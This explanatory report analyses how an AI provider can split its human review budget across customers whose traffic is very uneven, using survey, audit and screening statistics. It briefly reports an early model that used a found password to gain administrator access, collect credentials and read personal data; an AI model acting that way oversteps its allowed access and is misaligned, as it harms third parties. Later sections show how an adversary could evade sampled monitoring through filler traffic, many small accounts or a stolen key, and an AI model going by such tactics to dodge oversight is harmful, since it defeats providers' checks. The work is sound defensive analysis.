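# How AI providers should divide monitoring when a few automated customers send most of the traffic

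## How concentrated AI traffic is and what monitoring it involves

Usage monitoring is how an AI provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, checks how people and programs use that model. The provider looks for activity that breaks its rules, such as help with a cyberattack, and for AI systems that do damage nobody asked for. Software can check nearly all of the traffic, but people can read only a small fraction, so the provider has to decide which traffic they review. That decision is harder when, for example, ten customers send most of the traffic, because it is unclear whether they should also get most of the review.

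A few automated customers send most of the traffic, which is an obvious reason to focus monitoring on them. But a large customer may be running the same harmless job a million times, and someone who wants to misuse a model can do it from a small account.

In this report, a customer is the organisation that holds the account and the contract with the provider. An end user is a person or program that reaches the model through a customer's product, such as a programmer using a code editor whose maker buys access to the model. An agent is an AI system that carries out work over many steps, using tools, with little human input. A task is one complete agent run or one complete conversation. Screening is automated checking by a classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories) or by another model. Review is the close examination of a task by a person or an expensive model, and the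 review budget is the number of reviews a provider can afford in a period.

### Who sends the traffic

AI sales are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few customers account for most of the total. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards and can therefore see what its clients pay for software. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a piece for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Ramp's median client spends $136 per employee on AI each year. A client at the 90th percentile spends about $7,300, and one at the 99th almost $90,000.

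Ramp found that the top 1% of customers bring in 80% of enterprise revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*, and that share has held steady while more businesses have started to pay. The figure measures spending, not traffic, and covers only Ramp's own clients, whom Huang and colleagues describe as far more "tech forward" than most firms. It is good evidence that spending is very uneven, but weaker evidence for the exact 80%.

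Anthropic's own accounts are more reliable. Its S-1, the form it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives customer counts as of September 30. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists them: more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the previous twelve months, more than 1,900 were above $1 million, and about 250 were above $10 million. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, adds that the 11,900 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Roughly 10,000 of the 11,900 spent less than $1 million each, so together they spent less than $10 billion. The 1,900 or so above $1 million must then have supplied at least $16 billion, around 46% of Anthropic's revenue for the period.

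Anthropic's revenue seems to have become less concentrated among its largest customers. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together made up about 25%, or 21% in the third quarter. In 2025, two customers made up a similar share. The prospectus lists them at 12% each without naming them, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, an article for a Chinese technology outlet. Many assume they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that resell access to models, but 程 treats the names as investors' guesswork.

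Published dollar figures for those two companies also disagree. PYMNTS reports that they accounted for $1.2 billion of a $5 billion revenue milestone, close to a quarter. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, traces the $1.2 billion to an August 2025 news story that relied on unnamed sources and compared it with revenue of $4 billion, or 30%. The prospectus figure of 12% each is better for the year as a whole. Willison also argues that resellers have since become less important to Anthropic because its own coding agent, Claude Code, now competes with them for the same programmers, and the 2026 figures are consistent with this.

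OpenAI has published counts by volume instead. PYMNTS reports that more than 9,000 organisations have processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and nearly 200 have passed 1 trillion. (An API is the interface through which a customer's software calls a model, and a token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which providers meter and bill.) These counts cannot establish PYMNTS's interpretation that usage is spread widely across the customer base, because they are running totals with no figure for total usage over the same period. The largest 200 or so organisations must together have processed at least close to 200 trillion tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) gives an average of 8.6 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI's API in October 2025, and at that rate 200 trillion tokens is about 23 days of traffic. There is no public figure for how far the largest customers exceed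 1 trillion tokens, or for how many months their totals cover.

Customers that use many tokens don't always provide a large share of revenue. Meta's staff were using about 70 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, yet Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta makes up only 3–5% of Anthropic's revenue. The estimate comes from an outside model of the industry, not from either company. Token use was also concentrated within Meta. The same article describes an internal ranking of Meta's heaviest users, in which one employee accounted for roughly 280 billion tokens in 30 days. Some of this heavy use was waste, because employees set agents to do research for hours just to climb the ranking.

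Prices explain some of the gap between tokens and revenue. At the list prices in Sacra's profile, a dollar buys 500,000 input tokens on Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 or 20,000 output tokens on its Fable 5.1. Providers also cache text that a customer sends repeatedly and charge steeply discounted rates for reading it back, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

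Providers review tasks, and neither token counts nor revenue shows how many tasks a customer sends. In one biology project that Sacra mentions, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each. A request to sort one customer email into a category might use 500 tokens. A billion tokens could therefore be about 4,500 long agent runs or two million short requests, which would need very different review plans. No provider has published how its tasks are divided among its customers. Based on the revenue figures, tasks are probably concentrated too, but the customer that spends the most may not send the most tasks.

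Indirect sales and fast growth also make it harder to tie review to a customer's size. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site. Demirer and colleagues describe a further layer of aggregators, such as OpenRouter, which give developers a single connection to hundreds of models. One account can therefore represent many end users. Customers' spending can also grow quickly. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, Rijo notes, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much. A provider that sorted its customers by size in January would have a badly outdated list by summer.

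### How much of it runs without a person

The most direct evidence on automation comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that classify samples of Claude traffic. The September 2025 edition found that about 77% of API transcripts followed an automation pattern, compared with roughly half of conversations in the Claude app. In this pattern, the user or the user's software hands over a whole task. These figures measure how work is delegated. A person may still have started the task or may check the result afterwards, and the transcript would not necessarily show either.

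Newer evidence is less direct, but most of it suggests that agents' share has grown. Aubakirova and Midha report that work in which a model plans, calls tools and revises over many steps was the fastest-growing behaviour on OpenRouter in 2025, though they write for an investment firm and their data cover only that marketplace. Huang and colleagues estimate that coding, the field where agents were first widely adopted, brings in over 70% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue.

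Billing data are a poor guide to how much AI traffic is automated. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue, or 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay by consumption. But Anthropic moved its enterprise plan to a small fee per seat plus API prices for usage, a change that Willison dates to about November 2025, so an employee who talks to Claude Code all day now generates consumption revenue too. The share of tasks that run from start to finish with nobody watching remains unknown.

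### One request through the monitoring chain

A company might sell a tool that repairs software. When an end user reports a bug, the tool starts an agent that reads the code, runs tests and calls the model a few dozen times. In one of those calls, the agent requests a script that logs in to a remote server.

The first stage of monitoring is real-time screening, in which a classifier reads the request, and perhaps the answer as the model produces it, and can stop the exchange. For example, it would allow a request for a script that logs in to a server, because that is ordinary work. The classifier can do this while the text is in memory. The cost of screening rises with the number of tokens, but so does the customer's bill, so a provider can afford to screen its largest customers in full.

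The provider may then log the prompt and the response, along with the account, the time and the classifier's score. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after answering a request. For these customers, little more than the account records may remain.

Analysis across requests looks for patterns that a single call cannot reveal. In *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, van Ess (2026) quotes an account from Anthropic's filing of an incident in which an early version of a model could not abort an impossible task. The model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. A login script might have been one step in a sequence like that, and a reviewer could tell only by looking at the whole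 task.

The pattern can also span many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns by three Chinese AI laboratories to train their own models on Claude's answers. The campaigns produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. An account with that volume would not be near the top of a list sorted by traffic.

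Suspicious tasks go on to review, which quickly uses up the budget. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens, less than a single one of the biology agents used. At that pace, reading all of OpenAI's API traffic in October 2025 would have taken about 54 million people every day. Much of the text is repetition, because an agent sends its earlier steps back to the model with each new call. Even if nine tenths were repetition, reading the rest would still take five million people.

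The last step is enforcement, which means warning the customer, restricting the account or closing it. Staff have to establish what happened and deal with the customer, and the provider gives up income. In a filing quoted by van Ess, Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, and was booked "before restricting or terminating their access". That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the period's $33.2 billion in revenue. The money involved is also a reason to watch how a provider treats its largest accounts. The top five bring in about 5% of revenue each on average, and Kahn points out that many customers can leave with little or no notice.

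| Step | Main cost | Does it depend on stored content? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time screening | Computing | No |
| Logging | Storage | It creates the store |
| Analysis across requests | Computing | Yes, though scores and account records allow a weaker version |
| Review | Staff time, or computing if a model does it | Yes for people; a model can work before deletion |
| Enforcement | Staff time and lost revenue | Usually, as evidence |

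### Estimating misuse, finding it and deterring it

How a provider should divide its reviews depends on what it wants from them, and it usually wants several things at once.

One aim of monitoring is to estimate prevalence, the share of tasks that are harmful or break the rules. That takes a random sample, including tasks that look innocent. The nearest public figure, Anthropic's 5–7%, counts revenue from offending customers, and a customer can break the rules in only a handful of tasks out of millions. It also includes breaches of commercial terms, which may harm only Anthropic. In a sample of all traffic, ten customers who send most of the tasks would make up most of the sample. But if the provider wants to know the rate within each customer, a few hundred random tasks give about as good an estimate for a customer with ten million tasks as for one with a hundred thousand.

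To find harmful cases, reviewers should search where screening, past offences or odd patterns make harm most likely, weighted by how much harm a case could do, rather than sample at random. The S-1 mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated Claude Code in September 2025 into trying to break into about 30 targets, an episode van Ess also quotes. A random sample would probably have missed it. But reviewers learn little from a targeted search about the traffic it skips. If they open only flagged tasks and find that a third are harmful, the provider learns how often its flags are right but not how common harm is across all its traffic.

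Deterrence depends on what customers expect. A customer who believes that nobody looks at accounts below a certain size has no reason to behave on a small one, so even tiny accounts need some chance of review. The penalty matters as much as the chance of review. Whoever ran the 24,000 fraudulent accounts could lose any one of them and carry on, whereas a company that has built its product on Claude could lose its business. No threat would have deterred the agent that used the stolen password, but in such a case a provider can influence the customer, who decides how closely to supervise its agents and which passwords they can access.

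## Dividing one provider's review budget: a worked example

How a provider divides its reviews affects how well it can estimate, find and deter harm. The trade-offs are easier to see with a hypothetical provider that handles 1,000,000 tasks a day. Ten large customers send 80,000 tasks each, together making up 80% of the total, and 10,000 small customers send 20 each. The provider's reviewers can read 1,000 tasks a day, or one in a thousand.

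To begin with, suppose that reviewers recognise every harmful task they read and that tasks are unrelated to one another. The second assumption is unrealistic for customers who run the same software all day, and dropping it changes the results a lot.

### Four ways to divide 1,000 reviews

The simplest method is uniform sampling, where every task has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of review. Each large customer then gets about 80 reviews a day, and the small customers get about 200 between them. A small customer with 20 tasks a day has a 2% chance of being reviewed on any given day, so it waits about 50 days on average for its first review.

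Equal shares are the opposite extreme. With 10,010 customers, each gets a tenth of a review a day, so the ten large customers, who send 80% of the traffic, get about one review between them. A provider could also review every customer at least once. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which divides a fixed audit budget among groups of AI outputs, requires at least one audit in every group that isn't empty. That takes few reviews with a handful of groups, but reviewing each of 10,010 customers once would take the invented provider ten days.

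Power allocation lies between these extremes. Bankier proposed it in 1988 for surveys that need good figures both for a whole country and for each of its regions. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) gives the formula, in which a group's share of the sample is proportional to X^q × CV. X is the group's size, q is a constant that the planner chooses, and CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the provider has no reason to think customers differ in anything but size, it can treat CV as the same for all of them, and CV cancels out. Setting q to 1 then gives each customer reviews in proportion to its traffic, as uniform sampling does on average, and setting q to 0 gives equal shares.

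When q is one half, the number of reviews a customer gets is proportional to the square root of the number of tasks it sends. The square root of 80,000 is about 283 and the square root of 20 is about 4.5, so a large customer gets about 63 times as many reviews as a small one, although it sends 4,000 times as many tasks. The square roots for all 10,010 customers add up to about 47,550, so each large customer gets 1,000 × 283 / 47,550, or about six reviews a day.

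For this provider, the square root divides reviews between the two groups much as equal shares per customer would. The small customers are so numerous that they take 940 of the 1,000 reviews. An even split between the two groups would require a q of about 0.83, rather than the square root's 0.5.

Power allocation has done fairly well in survey research. Molefe and Clark (2015) found in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* that a simple version can do almost as well as the mathematically optimal design. Keto and Pahkinen tried eight methods on a register of Finnish flats for sale, and all had typical errors of 5.9% to 6.6% for the national total. But the largest Finnish area had only 12 times as many flats as the smallest, so the choice of method matters much more for a provider whose customers differ by a factor of 4,000.

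Keto and Pahkinen also describe a weighted mix of proportional and equal shares. If the invented provider divides half its budget proportionally and half equally, a large customer gets 40 reviews a day and a small one has about a 6% chance of a review. For this provider, the mix looks like a better compromise than square-root shares, because it gives each large customer nearly seven times as many reviews and lowers each small customer's chance of a review by about a third.

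| Method | Reviews per large customer per day | Reviews for all small customers together | Daily chance of a review for one small customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 80 | 200 | 2% |
| Half uniform, half equal | 40 | 600 | 6% |
| Square root of size | 6 | 940 | 9% |
| Equal shares | 0.1 | 999 | 10% |

### Limiting the rate of harm or the number of harmful tasks

Suppose the provider samples uniformly, and its reviewers read 80 tasks from one large customer and find none harmful. If a share p of the customer's tasks is harmful, the chance that 80 random tasks are all harmless is (1 − p)^80. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, and it is even lower at higher rates, so the provider can rule out rates above about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

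The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. For a sample of n tasks, the equation is (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For 80 reviews it gives 3.75%, very near the exact answer.

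For a customer with 80,000 tasks a day, a rate of 3.7% would mean almost 3,000 harmful ones. The clean sample can't rule out that many, but it isn't evidence that they exist. If one of the 80 sampled tasks had been harmful, the limit would be about 5.8%, or more than 4,600 tasks a day.

Suppose another customer sends 8,000 tasks a day and also has 80 clean reviews. The provider can rule out the same 3.7% rate, but at that rate this customer would send only about 300 harmful tasks a day. The number of reviews a customer needs therefore depends on whether the provider wants to limit the customer's rate of harmful tasks or the total number.

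To rule out a harmful-task rate above p, the provider needs about 3/p clean reviews. For a 1% rate, that is 300 reviews, whatever the customer's size. If the provider instead wants to rule out more than H harmful tasks a day from a customer that sends N tasks a day, it must exclude rates above H/N. That takes about 3N/H clean reviews, so the number needed grows in proportion to the customer's traffic.

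| Customer's tasks per day | Clean reviews to rule out a rate above 1% | Clean reviews to rule out more than 100 harmful tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 300 | 240 |
| 80,000 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 800,000 | 300 | 24,000 |

The provider needs to review a fixed number of tasks per customer to limit the rate, but a fixed fraction of each customer's tasks to limit the count (3% in the table's last column).

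A random sample of 300 reviews is as good for 800,000 tasks as for 8,000, because each draw has the same chance p of turning up a harmful task, however many tasks there are. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, works through an example in which about 15% of cattle have been exposed to a disease, and a vet wants to estimate that share to within three percentage points. The vet has to test 545 cattle from a population of a million. The same formula gives 517 for a population of 10,000, and 353 for 1,000.

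The right limit depends on the harm. If each harmful task hurts someone, for example by sending a fraudulent message, the count matters, and a customer with ten times the traffic needs ten times the reviews. If the question is whether a customer is running its business properly, the rate is more useful. At a 1% rate, a large customer sends 800 harmful tasks a day and a small one sends about one every five days, but they may be equally careless.

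Limiting each of the ten large customers to 100 harmful tasks a day would take 24,000 reviews, or 24 days of the whole budget. The provider could instead collect the reviews over a month, since 80 clean reviews a day for each customer add up to 2,400 in 30 days. But this only limits the average. A customer averaging 100 harmful tasks a day could run all 3,000 of the month's harmful tasks in one afternoon.

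The number 3,000 comes up again because it depends only on the sampling rate. If reviewers sample tasks at a rate r and find none harmful, there could still be up to about 3/r harmful tasks, for any group over any period. At a rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 in a day, whether the group is one large customer, all the small customers, or the whole provider.

The provider also shouldn't add up the limits for separate customers. Ten large customers with 80 clean reviews each have limits that sum to about 30,000 harmful tasks. If the provider pools the same 800 reviews first, the limit for all ten together is about 3,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits compounds the pessimism already in each one.

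Measuring a rare harm precisely takes far more reviews than ruling out a common one. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, the provider would need about 96,000 reviews, which is more than three months of its budget.

### When customers have different rates of harm

Each group's share of the reviews should depend on how much outcomes vary within the group, as well as on its size. Neyman allocation gives the most accurate overall estimate for a fixed number of reviews. It makes each group's share proportional to N × S, where N is the number of tasks in the group and S is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as "harmful", S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of the group's tasks that are harmful. When harm is rare, S is close to √p, so a group with nine times the rate of harm should have about three times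 the sampling rate.

Suppose that 0.1% of the large customers' tasks are harmful and 0.9% of the small customers' tasks are. The provider then has 2,600 harmful tasks a day, a rate of 0.26%. Neyman allocation assigns 572 reviews to the large customers, about 57 each, and 428 to the small ones. The standard error of the overall estimate, which is its typical distance from the truth, is 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would need about a third more reviews to match it. The half-and-half mix comes close, at 0.15 points. Square-root allocation gives 0.33 points, and equal shares give 2.5, which is far too large to measure a rate of 0.26%.

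Equal shares and the square root, the two worst divisions for measuring harm, are the best for finding it here because the small customers have the higher rate. In a day, reviewers could expect to find 2.6 harmful tasks with uniform sampling, 4.4 with Neyman allocation, 5.8 with the mix, 8.5 with the square root and 9 with equal shares. If the rates were swapped, uniform sampling would find 7.4 a day and equal shares about one. If both groups had the same rate, every division would find the same number on average. The best division for finding harm therefore depends on where the rate is highest, and a customer's size matters only if it helps predict that customer's rate. Tax authorities face the same conflict when they want one set of audits both to find cheating and to measure it.

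Neyman allocation can also make estimates for individual groups worse on average, as it did with the Finnish flats. Because flats in Helsinki varied a lot, it assigned the city 16 of the 112 sampled flats in Keto and Pahkinen's study, where proportional allocation assigned seven. The typical error for Helsinki fell from 23% to 14%, but the average error across all 14 areas rose from 16.5% to 18.4% because other areas had fewer flats in the sample. A provider that wants a decent estimate for every customer may not want the division that is best for estimating its overall total.

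A bigger difficulty is that the provider doesn't know the rates in advance, since the review is meant to measure them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring for this reason. They instead keep each group's share proportional to its size and, within each group, favour items that a model's scores suggest are likely to be errors.

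In one of their tests, a classifier of handwritten digits made errors on about 1% of images. With 100 human labels, their method's squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gain depends on the scores. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and combining groups and scores did about 1.65 times better. An AI provider's scores would come from screening, so the benefit would depend on how often the screening is wrong.

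Other recent work suggests more modest gains. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes the general problem of combining cheap but unevenly reliable AI signals with expensive human checks, as in content moderation and fraud review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how much human review can be avoided by sampling less where the AI is more reliable. Even when an AI judge's scores explained 80% of the variation in human scores for one group and 10% for the other, separate sampling rates cut the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%. A provider that can't estimate the differences between customers well probably shouldn't spend much effort fine-tuning their shares.

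Oversampling suspicious tasks doesn't fully solve the problem of rarity either. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of automated scanners that read transcripts of AI agents at work. The researchers expected few real violations in a random sample, so for each benchmark they aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanners caught were imprecise.

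### Correcting for unequal sampling

When some tasks are more likely to be reviewed than others, the share of reviewed tasks that are harmful is no longer a fair estimate of the harmful share of all traffic. The standard correction is Horvitz-Thompson weighting, which counts each harmful task that reviewers find as 1 divided by its chance of being selected for review.

For example, under the half-and-half mix, reviewers read 400 of the large customers' 800,000 tasks, or one in 2,000, and 600 of the small customers' 200,000, or about one in 333. Suppose they find two harmful tasks from large customers and six from small ones. Each of the two represents 2,000 tasks and each of the six represents about 333, so the estimate is 4,000 plus 2,000, or 6,000 harmful tasks a day, which is 0.6% of all tasks. Without weights, eight harmful tasks in 1,000 reviews would suggest 0.8%, which is too high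 because small customers are overrepresented in the sample.

Weighting removes the bias, so the estimate is right on average, but it still swings widely from day to day because the provider reviews such a small share of the large customers' tasks. Under the square-root division, each of those tasks has about a one-in-13,450 chance of review. If reviewers find one harmful task among them, the estimate rises by about 13,450, and if they find none, the large customers add nothing to it. Weighting also can't correct for tasks that have no chance of review. If the provider never reviews customers below a certain size, its estimate leaves out whatever harm they do.

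### How auditors treat large items

Financial auditors also work with heavy-tailed distributions, because a few payments often make up most of an organisation's spending. Many auditors sample payments with probability proportional to size, so a payment of €2,000 is twice as likely to enter the sample as one of €1,000.

Monetary-unit sampling is a common way to do this. Suppose an auditor wants to make 100 selections from €1,000,000 of spending. The auditor puts the payments in a random order and divides the total by 100 to get a sampling interval of €10,000. The auditor then picks a random euro in the first €10,000 and selects the payment that contains it, along with the payments that contain each 10,000th euro after it. A payment of €500 has a 5% chance of selection. A payment larger than the interval can't fall between two selection points, so the auditor always examines it.

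EU law requires this for some audits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) covers audits of spending from EU funds, such as the one for regional development. Auditors who use its version of monetary-unit sampling must examine every item above the interval, with a few exceptions, such as missing documents. They then calculate a new interval for the smaller items.

The invented provider could use the same method to choose customers, with tasks in place of euros. Say it wants to audit 100 customers a day and read ten tasks from each. The interval is 10,000 tasks, so all ten large customers are certain to get an audit. That leaves 90 audits for the 200,000 tasks of the small customers, and each small customer has a 0.9% chance. The provider would audit every large customer every day, but ten clean tasks only rule out rates of harm above about 26%. To limit the large customers'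 harmful tasks, it also has to read a larger sample from each of them.

The regulation allows a similar second step when one item covers many invoices: auditors can check a sample of the invoices and extrapolate. It also lets them cap the whole sample at 50 items for programmes whose controls work well, however much a programme spends. That fits the earlier result that a larger population doesn't need a larger sample when the aim is to measure a rate.

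A provider could also apply monetary-unit sampling to single tasks, with tokens as the measure of size. An agent run of 220,000 tokens would then be 440 times as likely to enter the sample as a 500-token request. This makes some sense, since a long run has more chances to go wrong. But while a false claim for a €500 payment can't cost the payer more than €500, a 500-token request can do enormous damage. An agent's access to things like passwords or payment systems may be a better measure of size than the length of its run.

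### Why repeated workflows make reviews less informative

When a large automated customer sends 80,000 tasks, many of them are usually related. The customer might run four workflows, such as sorting emails or checking invoices, each applying the same instructions to new data. If a workflow has a harmful purpose, most of its tasks will be harmful. After reading several tasks from one workflow, a reviewer learns little from the next.

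Epidemiologists have the same problem with cows in one herd, or patients at one clinic. They measure the similarity within a group with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when tasks from the same workflow are no more alike than any other tasks, and 1 when they are all the same in the respect that matters. Stevenson gives the formula for the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of reviews per workflow. Dividing the total number of reviews by D gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative.

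If the provider reads 80 tasks from four workflows, m is 20. With ρ at 0.5, D is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 80 reviews are worth about eight independent ones. As a rough guide, eight clean reviews only rule out rates above about 31%. A customer with 80,000 tasks a day could still have about 25,000 harmful ones, compared with 3,000 when the tasks were unrelated. With ρ at 1, the 80 reviews would be worth four, one per workflow. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about clinics, where measuring more than one patient has no advantage if all the patients are identical.

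The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and no provider seems to have published a measured value. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice are between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the 80 reviews would be worth about 17. But two runs of the same program are probably more alike than two students in the same class, so 0.5 is plausible.

The effective sample size is even smaller when workflows differ in size. If a random sample of 80 tasks contains 65 from one busy workflow and five from each of the other three, Stevenson's version of the formula for unequal groups gives an effective sample size of about three.

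The provider can read fewer tasks from each workflow. Five reviews from each of the four workflows make 20, and with a design effect of 3 they give as much information as 6.7 unrelated reviews. The full 80 gave as much as 7.6, so the last 60 added less than one unrelated review's worth of information. If all ten large customers were like this, the provider could move 600 reviews a day elsewhere and lose very little. It would need to know which tasks belong to which workflow, perhaps by grouping tasks that share the same instructions.

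But ρ depends on the type of harm. It is high when the workflow's purpose is harmful, because nearly every run is then harmful. It can be close to 0 when the harm comes from rare accidents, such as an agent using, in one run out of 10,000, a password it was never meant to have. In that case all 80 reviews count in full, but 80 is far too few to catch something so rare. A few reviews per workflow are therefore useful for checking what a customer is doing, but are unlikely to catch the occasional run that goes wrong.

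*Hodoscope* (2026) tested a more targeted way to find such problems. Its method compares the actions of one group of AI agents with those of other groups, then shows reviewers a varied selection of actions that are unusually common in that group. On all three sets of agent records tested, the first confirmed problem was among the first four actions the method selected. Methods that took into account how common an action was did 6 to 40 times better than random sampling or picking for variety alone. A provider could therefore compare a customer's workflow with similar ones elsewhere, or with the same workflow a week earlier, rather than choosing tasks only because they differ from each other.

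### The chance of catching a campaign

Some misuse comes as a campaign, a series of harmful tasks by the same people. If the provider samples each task at rate r, the chance that it misses one particular task is 1 − r, and the chance that it misses all K tasks in a campaign is (1 − r)^K. The chance that a reviewer reads at least one of them is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^K

At the uniform rate of one in a thousand, the chance of reading at least one task is 2% for a campaign of 20 tasks, 50% for 700 and 95% for 3,000. The last figure matches the rule of three because both come from the same equation. The fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. If each exchange had been a task, this provider would have had at most about an even chance of reading anything from a typical account.

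Reviewers can read a harmful task without recognising it, because a single step in an attack can look like ordinary work. If they recognise only half of the harmful tasks they read, the effective sampling rate is r/2, and the chance of catching the 3,000-task campaign falls from 95% to 78%.

How the provider divides its review budget determines where campaigns are easiest to hide. The table gives the chance that reviewers read at least one task from a 200-task campaign.

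| Method | All 200 tasks inside one large customer's traffic | 200 tasks spread over small customers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 18% | 18% |
| Half uniform, half equal | 10% | 45% |
| Square root of size | 1.5% | 61% |
| Equal shares | Less than 0.1% | 63% |

An adversary who knows these rates will use the accounts where they are lowest. Suppose the adversary will accept a 10% chance that a reviewer reads one of their tasks. Under uniform sampling, they can send about 105 tasks from any account. Under the square-root division, they can send only about 22 from small accounts but about 1,400 through a large customer. They might gain access to the large customer's account with a stolen key, or send tasks as an ordinary end user of its product.

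If every account were equally easy for an adversary to use and every harmful task did equal damage, the provider could do no better than uniform sampling. Raising the sampling rate for some accounts would mean lowering it for others, and the adversary would use those. But opening a small account is usually easier than breaking into a large customer's account, so the provider has good reason to sample small accounts at a higher rate. The difference shouldn't be so large that breaking into a large customer's account becomes worthwhile.

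A customer can also change its own sampling rate by changing its size. If the provider reads a fixed 80 tasks from each large customer, a customer that doubles its traffic with harmless filler halves the chance that a reviewer sees any particular harmful task. Under the square-root rule, doubling the traffic adds about 41% more reviews, so the chance for each task falls by about 29%. Under uniform sampling, filler doesn't help. The customer has to pay for the filler, but if the requests are short, the cost may not deter it much.

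Uniform sampling also works if the rate becomes public, as long as nobody can predict which tasks the provider will pick. If reviewers always read the first 1,000 tasks of the day, an adversary can avoid review by submitting tasks later.

Uniform sampling also doesn't stop an adversary from spreading a campaign over many accounts. If an adversary sends 2,000 harmful tasks from one account, there is an 86% chance that a reviewer reads at least one, and the adversary could then lose the account. If the adversary instead sends 20 tasks from each of 100 accounts, that chance is the same, but reviewers will catch only about two of the accounts on average. Unless the provider can trace the connection between the accounts, the adversary can keep using the other 98.

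## Automated screening of all traffic before human review

When harm is rare, nearly all the tasks in a random sample are harmless, so providers usually screen traffic before people review it. They run an automated check that uses little compute on every task, then run a model that uses more compute on the tasks that the check flags. People review the tasks that this model also flags.

### From a million tasks to a review queue

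Suppose that 100 of the invented provider's 1,000,000 daily tasks are harmful. A daily random sample of 1,000 tasks would include a harmful one about every ten days. The provider now adds a classifier that flags 90% of harmful tasks (its recall) and 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Each day it flags 90 harmful tasks and misses ten. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless tasks. Its precision, the share of flagged tasks that are harmful, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

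So more than 99% of the alerts are false, although the classifier is right about 99% of the tasks. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the prevalence of harm, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. When harm is this rare, F matters much more to precision than R does. Raising recall to 100% would add only ten true alerts a day and lift precision to 1.0%. Halving the false positive rate would lift it to 1.8%. For half of the alerts to be right, the classifier could flag only about one harmless task in 11,000.

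Screening still helps. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen alerts, they find about nine harmful tasks a day, roughly 90 times as many as with random sampling. But they never see the ten harmful tasks that the classifier missed, so some reviews should go to random unflagged tasks.

The second check reduces the number of alerts that people have to review. Suppose a costlier model keeps 90% of the harmful tasks it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. People then get 81 harmful tasks and about 500 harmless ones, so about one alert in seven is for a harmful task, and they have about 400 reviews left for the random sample. However, the second check misses nine harmful tasks, and it can't recover any that the first check missed. The 5% may also be optimistic, since harmless tasks that one model wrongly flags are likely to be wrongly flagged by another. If the second model keeps 20% of them,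 people get about 2,080 alerts, twice as many as they can read.

Running the cheap check first also saves money. If the second model costs 100 units per task, where one unit is the price of a cheap check, using it on everything would cost 100 million units a day. The two stages together cost about two million, half of it for the second model. If the cheap check had a false positive rate of 5%, the total would be about six million.

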